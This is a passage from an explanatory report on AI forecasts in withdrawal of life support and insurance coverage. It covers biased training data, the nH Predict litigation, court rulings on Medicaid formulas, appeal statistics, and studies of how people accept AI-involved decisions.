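A useful model can also look worse after a hospital adopts it. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. If doctors respond in time, the pressure never drops, so the warnings look like false alarms.

### Can statistics recover the missing outcomes?

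Prince and colleagues suggest giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions affected. How much less matters a great deal. If each of the 90 withdrawn patients counts as a fraction *w* of a patient, the estimated chance of survival is

2 / (10 + 90*w*).

Fully counting the patients whose treatment was stopped gives an estimated survival chance of 2%. Counting each as half a patient gives 3.6%, still below the hospital's 5% threshold. Only leaving them out gives the correct 20%, but that estimate depends on just ten patients, two of whom survived, which is compatible with a true chance anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

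Leaving out patients whose treatment was stopped also assumes that they were like the patients who stayed on treatment, who were usually healthier. Suppose half of another 100 patients are younger, with a 30% chance of surviving on treatment, and half are older, with a 10% chance. Doctors continue treatment for 40 of the younger patients, of whom 12 survive, and for ten of the older ones, of whom one survives. The survival rate among these 50 patients is 26%, but the average chance of surviving on treatment across all 100 is 20%.

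Developers can correct for this by modelling withdrawal explicitly. In this example, each younger patient who stayed on treatment stands for 1.25 younger patients (50/40), and each older one stands for five (50/10). The estimated number of survivors is then 12 × 1.25 + 1 × 5 = 20 out of 100, the correct figure. This is one way to build a prediction-under-intervention model, which estimates what would happen if doctors followed a particular course of treatment.

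The correction assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the decision to withdraw treatment and the patient's chances, and that doctors continued treatment for at least some patients of every kind. If they had withdrawn it from every older patient, weighting the remaining records could not show how many older patients would have survived. Records of patients whose families, like Ruth's, insist on continuing for religious reasons may provide some of the best evidence, because those reasons have little to do with the prognosis.

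Data from places that rarely withdraw treatment avoid much of this problem, but are useful only if patients and care there are similar enough to those elsewhere. Elmer and colleagues warn that doctors who are not allowed to withdraw treatment may still treat less intensively when they expect a bad outcome. Mertens and colleagues add that keeping more patients alive can strain a hospital's resources, which also affects results.

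Delaying a decision, as in a time-limited trial, assumes that signs of recovery will appear within the delay. UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) reports that patients who recover well often do not follow commands until nearly two weeks after the injury, so a three-day wait would be too short to identify them. Delay can also harm patients. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that 23% of the patients with two or more warning signs would have survived with severe disability if doctors had not withdrawn treatment, and some of them would not have wanted that.

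A cluster-randomised trial tests the model's effect directly. Researchers randomly choose some hospitals or teams to use the model, then compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other hospitals or teams. This needs no assumptions about missing outcomes, but Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Someone must also decide which outcomes count as better. If the model leads to more withdrawals of treatment, every extra death will count as harm in a trial that measures only survival, even when the patient would have refused treatment.

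### What a review committee needs to be told

Balcarcel and colleagues point out that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, does not require developers to report how a model's forecasts, and the treatment decisions that follow, might affect its performance. A committee may therefore have to ask. Before it relies on a forecast about Mr Doyle, it should have answers to these questions:

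1. How many patients like him were in the training data, and how many of them died after doctors withdrew or limited treatment?
2. Did the developers count those patients as ordinary deaths, give them less weight, leave them out or model the withdrawal?
3. How many similar patients stayed on treatment, for how long, and how many of them woke?
4. Does the percentage mean his chance if treatment continues, or his chance under the usual practice of the hospitals that supplied the data?
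5. Have doctors already used the model to make decisions, and have the developers retrained it on the results?

Ruth should get the answers too. If she hears only that her father has "a 2% chance", that sounds like a fact about him. Hearing that "two of 100 similar patients survived, but doctors stopped treating 90 of them" would give her a reason to ask what happened to the other ten. If the developers can't say, the committee should treat the 2% as a description of what hospitals have done with patients like him, and use other evidence to estimate his chance of waking.

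## What happened when algorithms were used to end paid care?

Hospitals have barely begun to use AI systems in decisions about life support, but American insurers and state governments have used algorithms for more than a decade to help decide how much care to pay for and when to stop paying. The people affected had formal rights to notice and appeal, so their cases show how well those rights worked in practice.

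Stopping payment differs from switching off a ventilator because the care can continue if the family pays for it. An insurer that made a mistake can pay later, much as the government could have repaid Eldridge. But many families can't afford to pay while they wait. KFF, a health policy research organisation, cites an average Medicare payment of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that also provides rehabilitation. A patient who goes home too early to avoid such a bill may fall and break a hip, which a later payment can't undo.

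The two sides of the dispute are different too. Ruth is arguing against her father's doctors, but a patient whose insurer stops paying often has a doctor's support. The insurer also keeps the money it doesn't spend.

These disputes should be easier to settle than Ruth's, because there is a standard for coverage. Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility only if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and in practice can get it only there. When doctors disagree about whether a patient meets this standard, they disagree mostly about evidence. If notice and appeal don't catch mistakes here, they are unlikely to do better where people also disagree about values.

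### The nH Predict dispute

More than 30 million Americans get their Medicare benefits through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a fixed amount for each member. The largest of these insurers, UnitedHealthcare, uses a sister company called naviHealth to manage members' care after they leave hospital. naviHealth uses a forecasting tool called nH Predict.

In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), families suing the companies say the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists the tool's estimates, including how long the patient will stay in the facility, how much their functioning will improve, how much therapy they will need, what help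 they will need at home and how likely they are to return to hospital.

The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026), a prominent critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth Group, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), admits that it did not cover Lokken's care after the denial and that there were appeals on his behalf, but denies that it let an algorithm make its decisions.

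The families allege that the company told staff to keep stays within 1% of the tool's forecast and disciplined or fired those who did not. They also allege that it refused to show patients their forecasts, calling them proprietary, and that it started a new review as soon as a patient won an appeal. The company denies all of this. Potter traces the 1% target to internal naviHealth documents for 2023, which the news site STAT reported. For a 17-day forecast, 1% is about four hours, which would leave staff almost no room for judgement. If the target applied to the average across many patients, though, staff could let one patient stay longer when another left early.

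According to UnitedHealth Group, about 1,500 nurses, therapists and similar professionals work as care coordinators and review ongoing stays. They can approve more days but cannot refuse them. The company says only naviHealth's doctors, who number about 122, can refuse them, and that they use Medicare's criteria and do not rely on nH Predict. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* calls nH Predict a guide for telling families and facilities what help a patient may need.

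The company says that coordinators use the forecast to help choose the date of the next review. The forecast could therefore affect when coverage ends even if no doctor looks at it. Suppose two patients are recovering equally slowly, but the tool predicts 17 days for one and 30 for the other. A coordinator may check on day 17 whether the first still qualifies, but not check the second until about day 30. If both are borderline cases, the first is more likely to lose coverage early. A rule that only doctors may refuse care would not prevent this.

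### What Senate investigators found

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024) reports a review by staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations of more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for care in nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities alone, its refusal rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. Its rate for all types of care hardly changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%.

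The increase is large, and the staff found no sign that patients had come to need less of this care, but the figures don't show that nH Predict caused it. They cover refusals to admit a patient, not decisions to end a stay, and UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the tool did not decide admissions. The timing is also unclear, because UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth began some of this work in July 2019, while the Senate staff describe 2022 as the first full year in which it managed these patients. The company was also trying out other kinds of automation in the same period.

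One of those was a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to human reviewers. In early tests, reviewers worked faster and refused more requests. According to the minutes of a company committee, they refused more because they were finding evidence against the requests that they had missed before. That may be true, because a higher refusal rate can mean fewer wrong approvals, but it can also mean more wrong refusals. The committee would have needed a check by independent doctors to tell which.

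In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to find and correct its mistakes before patients had to appeal. It could also use them to be stricter with patients who were unlikely to appeal.

The investigators' most direct evidence about ended stays is a single case from 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. The tool seems to have predicted that a patient would need 16.6 days in a nursing facility, and the patient's lawyer said naviHealth ended coverage on day 17. This fits the families' claim that staff followed the forecast, but it also fits the company's account if the forecast set the review date and a doctor then decided independently. To tell which account is right, investigators would need to know how often stays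 ended on the predicted day across thousands of patients, and how often doctors reviewed a case and let the patient stay.

### Where the lawsuit stands

The families sued in November 2023, and by late 2026 no court had ruled on whether their central claim is true. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the case because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws the families had relied on. The two surviving contract claims concern whether UnitedHealthcare kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims.

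The case will therefore not settle whether Lokken needed more rehabilitation or whether nH Predict's forecasts were accurate. If the families win, they will have shown that the wrong decision-maker cut off their care.

The families have made more progress in getting information. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) requires the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, what savings the company expected, and how it rewarded care coordinators. The company can withhold the source code, data and rules, so an outside expert would find it hard to test the tool, but the families may learn how staff used its forecasts.

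*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The case was to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Both dates may have changed, because on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended a deadline for expert evidence and told the two sides to propose changes to the other deadlines.

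At the same hearing, the court let the company add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally do not reconsider prices that a regulator has accepted. This could matter a great deal because, in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the families give as one measure of their loss the amount they overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised review. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit, set out in *Plaintiffs’ First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023).

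### Does a 90% reversal rate mean a 90% error rate?

The families allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. They base this on another allegation, that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. They make that allegation "upon information and belief", meaning they think it is true but have not yet proved it. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from a study of insurance sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage.

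Better figures exist for requests to start care. Potter gives totals for 2023. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) covers admissions to skilled nursing facilities in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). PALTmed (2026), a professional society for long-term care, summarises that report's findings for 19 companies, and the American Hospital Association (AHA) summarises a companion report on two other kinds of facility.

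| Type of denial | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Standing of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials attributed to nH Predict | About 0.2% | Over 90% | Allegations, which the company denies |
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2023 | About 12% | Over 80% | Reported by Potter |
| Admission to skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | Inspector general |
| Admission to rehabilitation hospitals, 2024 | – | 43% | Inspector general |
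| Admission to long-term care hospitals, 2024 | – | 36% | Inspector general |

The last two rows show that insurers do not reverse every appealed denial, which makes the 95% reversal rate for nursing facilities more troubling. But most patients never appealed, so that rate is not the share of all denials that were wrong.

Take 1,000 denied admissions to nursing facilities. Patients or their doctors appeal 180 of them and win 171. Nobody tests the other 820. If *u* is the share of those that would also have been reversed, the share of all denials that would fail on appeal is

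0.18 × 0.95 + 0.82 × *u*.

The share of all denials that would have been reversed if tested ranges from about 17%, if none of the untested denials would have been reversed, to about 99%, if all of them would have been. The families' alleged figures give a wider range, from about 0.2% to nearly 100%.

People probably appeal when they have a strong case, which would make *u* lower than 95%, but the patients who most need care may be too ill to appeal, which would make it higher. Reversals are also an imperfect sign of error. An insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor has sent a record that was missing the first time, and a patient with a good case may lose because nobody sends the missing record.

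Independent doctors can estimate *u* by reviewing a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general did this in 2022 for a week of Medicare Advantage denials from June 2019, and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's rules. The review covered all kinds of care and is now old, but it shows how much the error rate in a random sample can differ from the reversal rate among people who appeal.

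An error rate for denials is not the same as an algorithm's error rate. DistilINFO, a trade publication, reports that naviHealth handled about half of the nursing-facility requests in the inspector general's study, and that insurers overturned 97% of its denials on appeal. But UnitedHealth Group says that coordinators stopped using the nH Predict algorithm for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the period studied. If so, people made these mistakes without it.

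### Two formulas that courts stopped

When a patient wins an appeal, the insurer pays for that patient's care but keeps using the method that produced the denial. In Idaho and Arkansas, disabled people challenged the method itself. Both cases concerned Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, which pays for carers who help people live at home.

Idaho gave adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget, which a formula calculated from an assessment of their needs. In 2011 many budgets fell sharply. The state's letters did not properly explain why, and when lawyers asked for the formula, officials called it a trade secret.

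Suppose a man's care budget drops from $60,000 to $45,000. An assessor may have wrongly recorded that he can now dress himself, or his assessment may be unchanged and the state may have given less weight to help with dressing. His family could correct the assessor's mistake by showing how he dresses. To challenge the new weighting, they would need to see the formula and know why the state changed it. If the state sends them only the new total, they can't tell which argument to make.

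The participants sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. A federal judge ordered the state to restore the earlier budgets until it could send adequate notices, and an appeals court upheld this in 2015. The following year the judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that using it violated due process. The state had built it from a small set of records, after discarding about two thirds of the original set because they were incomplete or made no sense. The judge required the state to fix the formula, test it regularly, and make appeals easier to use. The state later agreed in a settlement to develop a new method.

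In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person received. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a long questionnaire and gave each group a set number of hours. Nurses could no longer add hours for someone who needed more. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. The legal fight revealed that the software had been mishandling cerebral palsy, so some people had received too few hours even by the algorithm's own rules.

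*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* concerned a failure to notify the public. State law requires agencies to announce a new rule and accept comments before adopting it, but the announcement had not mentioned the new way of setting hours of care. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the people who had sued. In 2018 a trial judge barred the method because the state had never properly adopted it, and the state later moved to a different assessment.

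The Idaho ruling did more than the Arkansas rulings to protect people from a bad formula. The Arkansas courts did not decide whether 32 hours were enough for Dobbs, and the state could have adopted much the same algorithm after asking for public comments. Still, those comments might have revealed the algorithm's problem with cerebral palsy before anyone lost hours. In both states, people learned what was wrong only because they had lawyers who could force officials to explain the method.

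### The rules that followed

Since 2024, Medicare has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about whether care is necessary on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history and the doctor's recommendations. A doctor or other professional with relevant expertise must review a denial before the insurer issues it. In a February 2024 memo, Medicare told insurers that they may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end care because of the prediction alone. They must first reassess the patient and find that he or she no longer qualifies. This forbids what the families in Lokken's case say happened to them. Medicare also proposed rules specifically about AI for 2026, but did not adopt them.

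A 2024 California law, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to let AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must make those decisions, and any AI tool must consider the patient's own records instead of relying only on group data. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. Arizona's was the last to take effect, in July 2026.

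Nebraska does not allow an algorithm to be the sole basis for a denial, so a doctor who reads a forecast and agrees with it has probably complied. Texas is stricter and forbids reviewers to use an automated system to make a denial, even in part. The Texas rule will be hard to enforce, though, if an insurer can say that its software only chose the date of the review.

State laws also don't cover many of the people most affected, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. The Minnesota court dismissed most of the families' claims for this reason. A Californian in one of these plans generally has to rely on Medicare's rules instead of the state's.

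All these rules depend on the doctor doing more than signing. Potter describes a lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, whose doctors allegedly denied claims in batches at about one a second. If so, a physician formally made each denial but could not have read the patient's records. The Senate staff shared this worry and recommended that Medicare do more to stop predictive tools from unduly influencing reviewers.

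Medicare itself has begun to test AI review. Its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot started in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run for six years. Private companies use AI to help review requests for certain procedures, such as implanted nerve stimulators and some skin substitutes, in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required approval in advance. Only a clinician can refuse a request. WISeR reviews treatment before it starts, so it does not decide whether care should stop or continue. The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, adjusted for the quality of their work, which gives them a reason to refuse requests. Savings alone won't show whether the pilot works, because wrong refusals also save money.

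### Appeals that few people make

Suppose Mr Doyle wakes, improves and moves to a nursing facility under a Medicare Advantage plan. On Monday, Ruth receives a notice that coverage will end on Wednesday. To get a fast review, she must ask by noon on Tuesday. An organisation independent of the insurer will then decide, and if she loses she can appeal further, eventually to a judge. Her formal protections are stronger here than in a Texas dispute about his ventilator, because an outsider can reverse the decision itself. But she has about a day to understand the notice and decide whether to contest it, and if she loses she may owe for every extra day he stays.

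Even if she wins, the insurer can review his case again and send another notice. Suppose 60% of families appeal each notice and 90% of those appeals succeed. Then 54% of patients still have coverage after one notice, and only 16% do after three.

Those numbers are invented, and whether insurers wear families down in this way is disputed. Two senators asked UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS for data that would help settle the question, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*. They wanted to know by 28 July 2026 how many notices the insurers had sent to patients in nursing facilities, how many patients had appealed and won, and how many of those patients had then received another notice.

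These patients lack contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. A right to appeal provides this only if people can use it in time. In the inspector general's figures on nursing-facility admissions, insurers lost 95% of appeals, yet about 83% of their denials stood because few were appealed. An insurer in that position has little financial reason to make fewer mistakes. Reviewing a random sample of denials would put more pressure on insurers, because they would have to answer for mistakes that patients lacked the time, health or money to challenge.

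## Do people accept an AI decision to stop treatment?

People rarely appeal a decision they accept, so mistakes will go uncorrected if families too readily accept decisions that an AI system has shaped. If families reject these decisions, hospitals can expect disputes however accurate the system is.

In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a survey of 13,806 patients in 43 countries, 57.6% had a generally positive view of AI in medicine. Support may be much weaker for AI that decides alone. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, about 20 members of hospital advisory councils rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 4.29 for "AI has a role in healthcare", but 1.38 for letting AI make treatment decisions autonomously. This group was small, highly educated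 and almost entirely white, so other patients may feel differently.

### A robot doctor and a man in a coma

The most direct evidence about life support comes from eight experiments with 5,837 participants, reported in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari et al., 2025). The paper uses "euthanasia" mostly to mean withdrawing life support, which many ethicists would not call euthanasia. Participants read a story set in 2051 about Andy, who has been in a coma since a traffic accident five years earlier. A doctor reviews his case, concludes that he will most likely never regain consciousness, and decides what to do about his ventilator.

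In the first experiment, the doctor was either a human or a robot, and either turned the ventilator off or kept it on. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated six statements about the decision, such as that the doctor "did what was right", from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree). The average of the six ratings measured moral approval.

Among 628 English speakers, approval of turning the ventilator off was 0.76 points lower for the robot than for the human (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.04). Among 301 Czech speakers, the gap was 0.52 points (0.14 to 0.90). Neither group showed a significant gap in approval of keeping it on. On the whole, participants approved of turning the ventilator off more than of keeping it on, so they were not simply objecting to ending Andy's life.

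People approve moderately less of withdrawing treatment when an AI is involved in the decision. When Laakasuo and colleagues pooled their comparisons of humans and robots, approval of withdrawal was 0.24 standard deviations above average if only humans took part and 0.08 below average if an AI did. Because the difference is only about a third of a standard deviation, many participants approved of the robot's decision more than others approved of the human's.

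Three further experiments split the work between an adviser and a decision-maker. Approval of withdrawal was highest when both were human and lowest when both were machines. In the two simpler experiments, a human doctor acting on an AI's recommendation also received clearly less approval than an all-human team. Even if hospitals use AI only as an aid, as Prince and colleagues recommend, people may therefore approve of withdrawal less than if no AI were involved.

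### Why only when treatment stops?

Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people may be cautious because wrongly stopping treatment ends the life of someone who might have woken. Someone who trusts a machine's prognosis less than a doctor's therefore has more reason to object when the machine stops treatment.

To test whether trust in the doctor's ability matters, the researchers told 1,089 people that the doctor was either precise and admired by colleagues or constantly made mistakes. When the human and the robot were both highly competent, the gap for turning the ventilator off shrank to 0.15 points and was no longer significant. But a gap of 0.47 points appeared for keeping it on, again in the human's favour. Competence seems to matter, but caution cannot explain why people would object to a competent robot keeping a patient alive.

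Another experiment, with 1,097 people, involved only AI doctors. Their methods were described as either easy or not easy to explain, and their stated accuracy ranged from 77% to 97%. Explainable systems scored 0.21 points higher. The researchers estimated that an extra 12 percentage points of accuracy would make up for being unexplainable. The experiment had no human doctor for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the original gap comes from poor explanations.

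The evidence that people accept human and AI decisions equally when a patient asks to die is weaker than some summaries suggest. In this experiment, 830 people read about a conscious, terminally ill patient who repeatedly asked a human or robot doctor for help. The doctor withheld a respirator, withdrew one, gave pain relief that also caused death, or gave deep sedation in order to cause death. Participants rated the human doctor significantly higher in every case except withdrawal of the respirator, where the estimated gap was 0.29 points (−0.11 to 0.70). That range includes both zero and 0.43, the average gap across all four treatments. The abstract and the University of Turku's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less than those made by humans* (2025) give lethal injection as an example of where the gap disappeared, but in the data the gap remained when the doctor gave drugs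 in order to cause death.

Laakasuo and colleagues registered their plans in advance but ask readers to treat all eight experiments as exploratory, because none of their hypotheses was consistently supported. The basic gap is fairly secure, since it appeared in English, Czech and Finnish samples. The findings about competence and about the patient's own request each come from a single experiment, which other researchers should repeat before a hospital relies on the result.

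The word "robot" may also have affected the answers. In Laakasuo (2023), *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people judged some decisions more harshly when a photograph showed the decision-maker as a creepy-looking robot. Someone who reads about a robot doctor may picture a machine standing over the bed. Ruth would more likely see a percentage on a screen and have a doctor explain it.

### Accepting a decision you dislike

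People can accept a decision without approving of it. Ruth might think the committee was wrong about her father but still accept its authority to decide. The American psychologist Tom Tyler has long studied why people do this. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he used interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and the courts. He found that their views of these authorities depended more on whether the authorities had treated them fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted.

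Tyler's research points to four things that people look for:

- voice, the chance to tell their side before the decision;
- neutrality, meaning that the decision-maker applies the same rules to everyone;
- respect, including courtesy and attention to their rights;
- trustworthy motives, the sense that the decision-maker is sincerely trying to do right by them.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) summarises his account and adds another element, explanations that people can understand. An AI system might do well on neutrality, since it can apply the same formula to every patient. But it has no motives for Ruth to trust, so she would have to judge the motives of the people who chose it and of those who act on its output.

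Psychologists have two main explanations for why procedure matters to people. People may want a say because it helps them get a better result. Fair treatment may also matter because it shows them that they are respected members of the group, as Tyler and Allan Lind argue in their relational account. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, some students could comment on a work target only after it was final. They still thought the process was fairer than students who couldn't comment at all did. Their comments couldn't have changed the target, so they must have valued commenting for some reason other than a better result. This supports the relational account, but it also means that people can value a hearing that has no effect.

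### Reasons, appeals and human oversight

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tested the two explanations on 1,919 American job seekers. Each participant made eight choices, each between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants, and which safeguards they offered.

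| Change to the system | Increase in the chance that people chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after the AI makes suggestions, instead of the AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| The AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass | 25.7 |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
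| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |

The value people placed on an appeal hardly changed with how often the system made mistakes. If they valued appeals only for correcting mistakes, an appeal should have mattered more when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants than when it wrongly rejected 10%, because there would be three times as many mistakes to correct. Wang and colleagues think people may value procedure partly for its own sake, but they acknowledge other explanations, such as that people expected appeals to work badly in a system that made many mistakes.

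People liked AI screening followed by a human decision nearly as much as having a human decide every case. But with screening, no human sees the applicants the AI rejects unless the system also offers an appeal. People did not prefer having a human decide every case more strongly when the error rate was high. The label "human decides" seems to have reassured them whether or not the human could have helped them.

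Earlier research found less benefit from human involvement. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people a fictional loan process. Explanations made the information seem fairer, and a right to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but the study found no evidence that human oversight helped. Even with an appeal, some people felt they had little voice or influence.

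The human's role may explain the difference. In the loan study, a human checked only cases where the AI had low confidence, while in the hiring study a human made the final decision. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a city's attempts to find illegal holiday rentals. Participants rated a human working with an AI as more capable, more benevolent and more honest than an AI alone. Those who thought the decision-maker was capable and honest also tended to think the process was fair.

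Reasons also help, particularly when they address the person's own case. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 Germans official letters about a refugee's request to move, a nursery place and a university application. In the nursery example, a mother learned that her daughter had not got a place. Depending on the version, the letter gave no reason, said only that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations", stated the general rule, or stated the rule and applied it to her case. The letter either had an official's signature or said that the decision was fully automated.

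When the decision letter gave no reasons, people rated automated decisions about 0.58 points less fair than human ones on a 7-point scale. When the letter explained what had caused the result in that case, the gap fell to 0.17 points. This kind of explanation raised the fairness rating of automated decisions by 1.22 points and of human decisions by 0.82 points.

The letter that mentioned only "applicable regulations" gave people no useful information, but it still raised ratings. The increase was 0.30 points for automated decisions, about a quarter of the effect of a real explanation, and 0.39 points for human decisions, nearly half the effect. People can tell an empty reason from a real one, but not well enough for us to infer from their ratings which they received.

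People's acceptance of an AI system may also depend on which of its features they hear about. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a UK experiment in which people were given descriptions of AI used in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions of the AI's efficiency raised trust in government but made people feel less in control. Trust and perceived control both fell sharply when the description stressed that people could not understand the AI's decisions, challenge them, or easily go back to doing without it.

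### What doctors hope and fear

Doctors would have to explain an AI's output to families, so their doubts matter too. In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) surveyed 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 specialists in internal medicine in Germany, asking them to imagine a program that uses the medical record of a patient like Mr Doyle to predict what he would want.

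The doctors were wary of the idea but did not reject it. When asked to describe the opportunities in their own words, 122 mentioned faster decisions and 88 mentioned objectivity. Among the risks, 146 wrote about dehumanising the decision, 55 about doctors relying too much on the program and 46 about wrong predictions. Three saw no new risks, and 21 saw no new opportunities. One doctor feared discrimination against disabled people, because many healthy people cannot imagine living with a disability that others find compatible with a good life.

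The doctors thought more highly of human ethics consultation. About 82% had access to it, and nearly 92% of the rest wanted it. One doctor valued these consultations because they make staff and relatives pause and ask whether what they are doing is good and whether the patient wants it. A program that quickly produces a percentage could take away the occasion for that conversation. Doctors mentioned speed more often than any other benefit, so the same feature may both attract them to the program and make it harmful.

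The survey measured reactions to an imaginary program, and doctors may change their minds once they have used a real one. Thirty-six Dutch doctors helped Thoral and colleagues build their system, which shows that some are willing to take part in such projects, but the researchers did not ask them whether they would follow the system's advice.

### From a story about Andy to Ruth

The English speakers in the first experiment about Andy were paid to take part, spent about four minutes on it, and were not losing someone close to them. The stories also left out most of what makes Ruth's case difficult. Andy had been unconscious for five years, not three weeks, and no relative objected. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that future stories include a patient's written wishes or the family's consent, either of which might change the result.

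Ruth also disagrees with the typical participant about the decision itself. Most of these experiments report averages, and on average people preferred to turn Andy's ventilator off. But a hospital needs to know whether people who want treatment to continue will accept a decision to stop it. A procedure could have high average approval and still be unacceptable to nearly every devout family whose wishes are overruled.

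Real families may react more or less strongly than study participants do. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that fair procedure matters most to people who get a bad result, so Ruth may care more about a hearing than someone reading about Andy does. But she may be too exhausted to notice how the committee reached its decision. Even people who have thought about intensive care in advance may be poor guides to how families will react. Donaldson, Keywood and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive care decision-making, survival and dying well*, studied 26 former intensive care patients because many people have to accept or refuse this treatment without knowing what it is like.

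Researchers could learn more by interviewing families some months after a dispute and comparing hospitals that used an AI forecast with similar ones that did not. A relative who says "I accept it" may mean only that nothing can bring the patient back, so researchers should ask separately whether the family thinks the decision was right and whether it thinks the hospital was entitled to make it.

### Can a pleasant process hide a wrong?

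People may go along with a process they do not consider legitimate. Wang and colleagues found that 7.8% of job seekers doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring but still intended to apply to employers that used it, perhaps because they needed a job. A family whose relative depends on the only hospital nearby has even less choice, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the family considers the process legitimate.

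Sincere acceptance does not prove legitimacy either, because people can accept a decision for reasons unrelated to whether it deserves respect. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes an experiment in which 181 people saw decisions go against their own preferences. An AI interviewer had collected other people's views and the experiences behind them, and some participants used an interactive display of them. These participants rated the decisions as more legitimate than the others did. This may be a good result, because learning why others disagree can be a reason to respect a decision. But a similar display could also make people more willing to accept a bad decision.

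Suppose an insurer wrongly stops paying for 100 patients' treatment, and 20 families appeal and win. The insurer then makes its letters warmer and adds a paragraph about each patient, and only 10 families appeal and win. Families would report being happier in a survey, but the insurer would correct half as many mistakes. None of these experiments measured whether kinder letters reduce appeals. They do show that a meaningless reason can make a decision seem fairer, so an organisation could improve its fairness ratings without improving its decisions.

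A decision can be legitimate even if people reject it. Participants judged the same decision about Andy, based on the same prognosis, more harshly when a robot made it. This may be a prejudice, like trusting a doctor less because of their accent, which does not reduce the doctor's authority. But people may also have a good reason to dislike AI decisions, such as that nobody can hold a machine responsible for a mistake. We cannot tell which from a rating on a 7-point scale, and whether such a reason makes the decision illegitimate depends on what gives a decision-maker authority.

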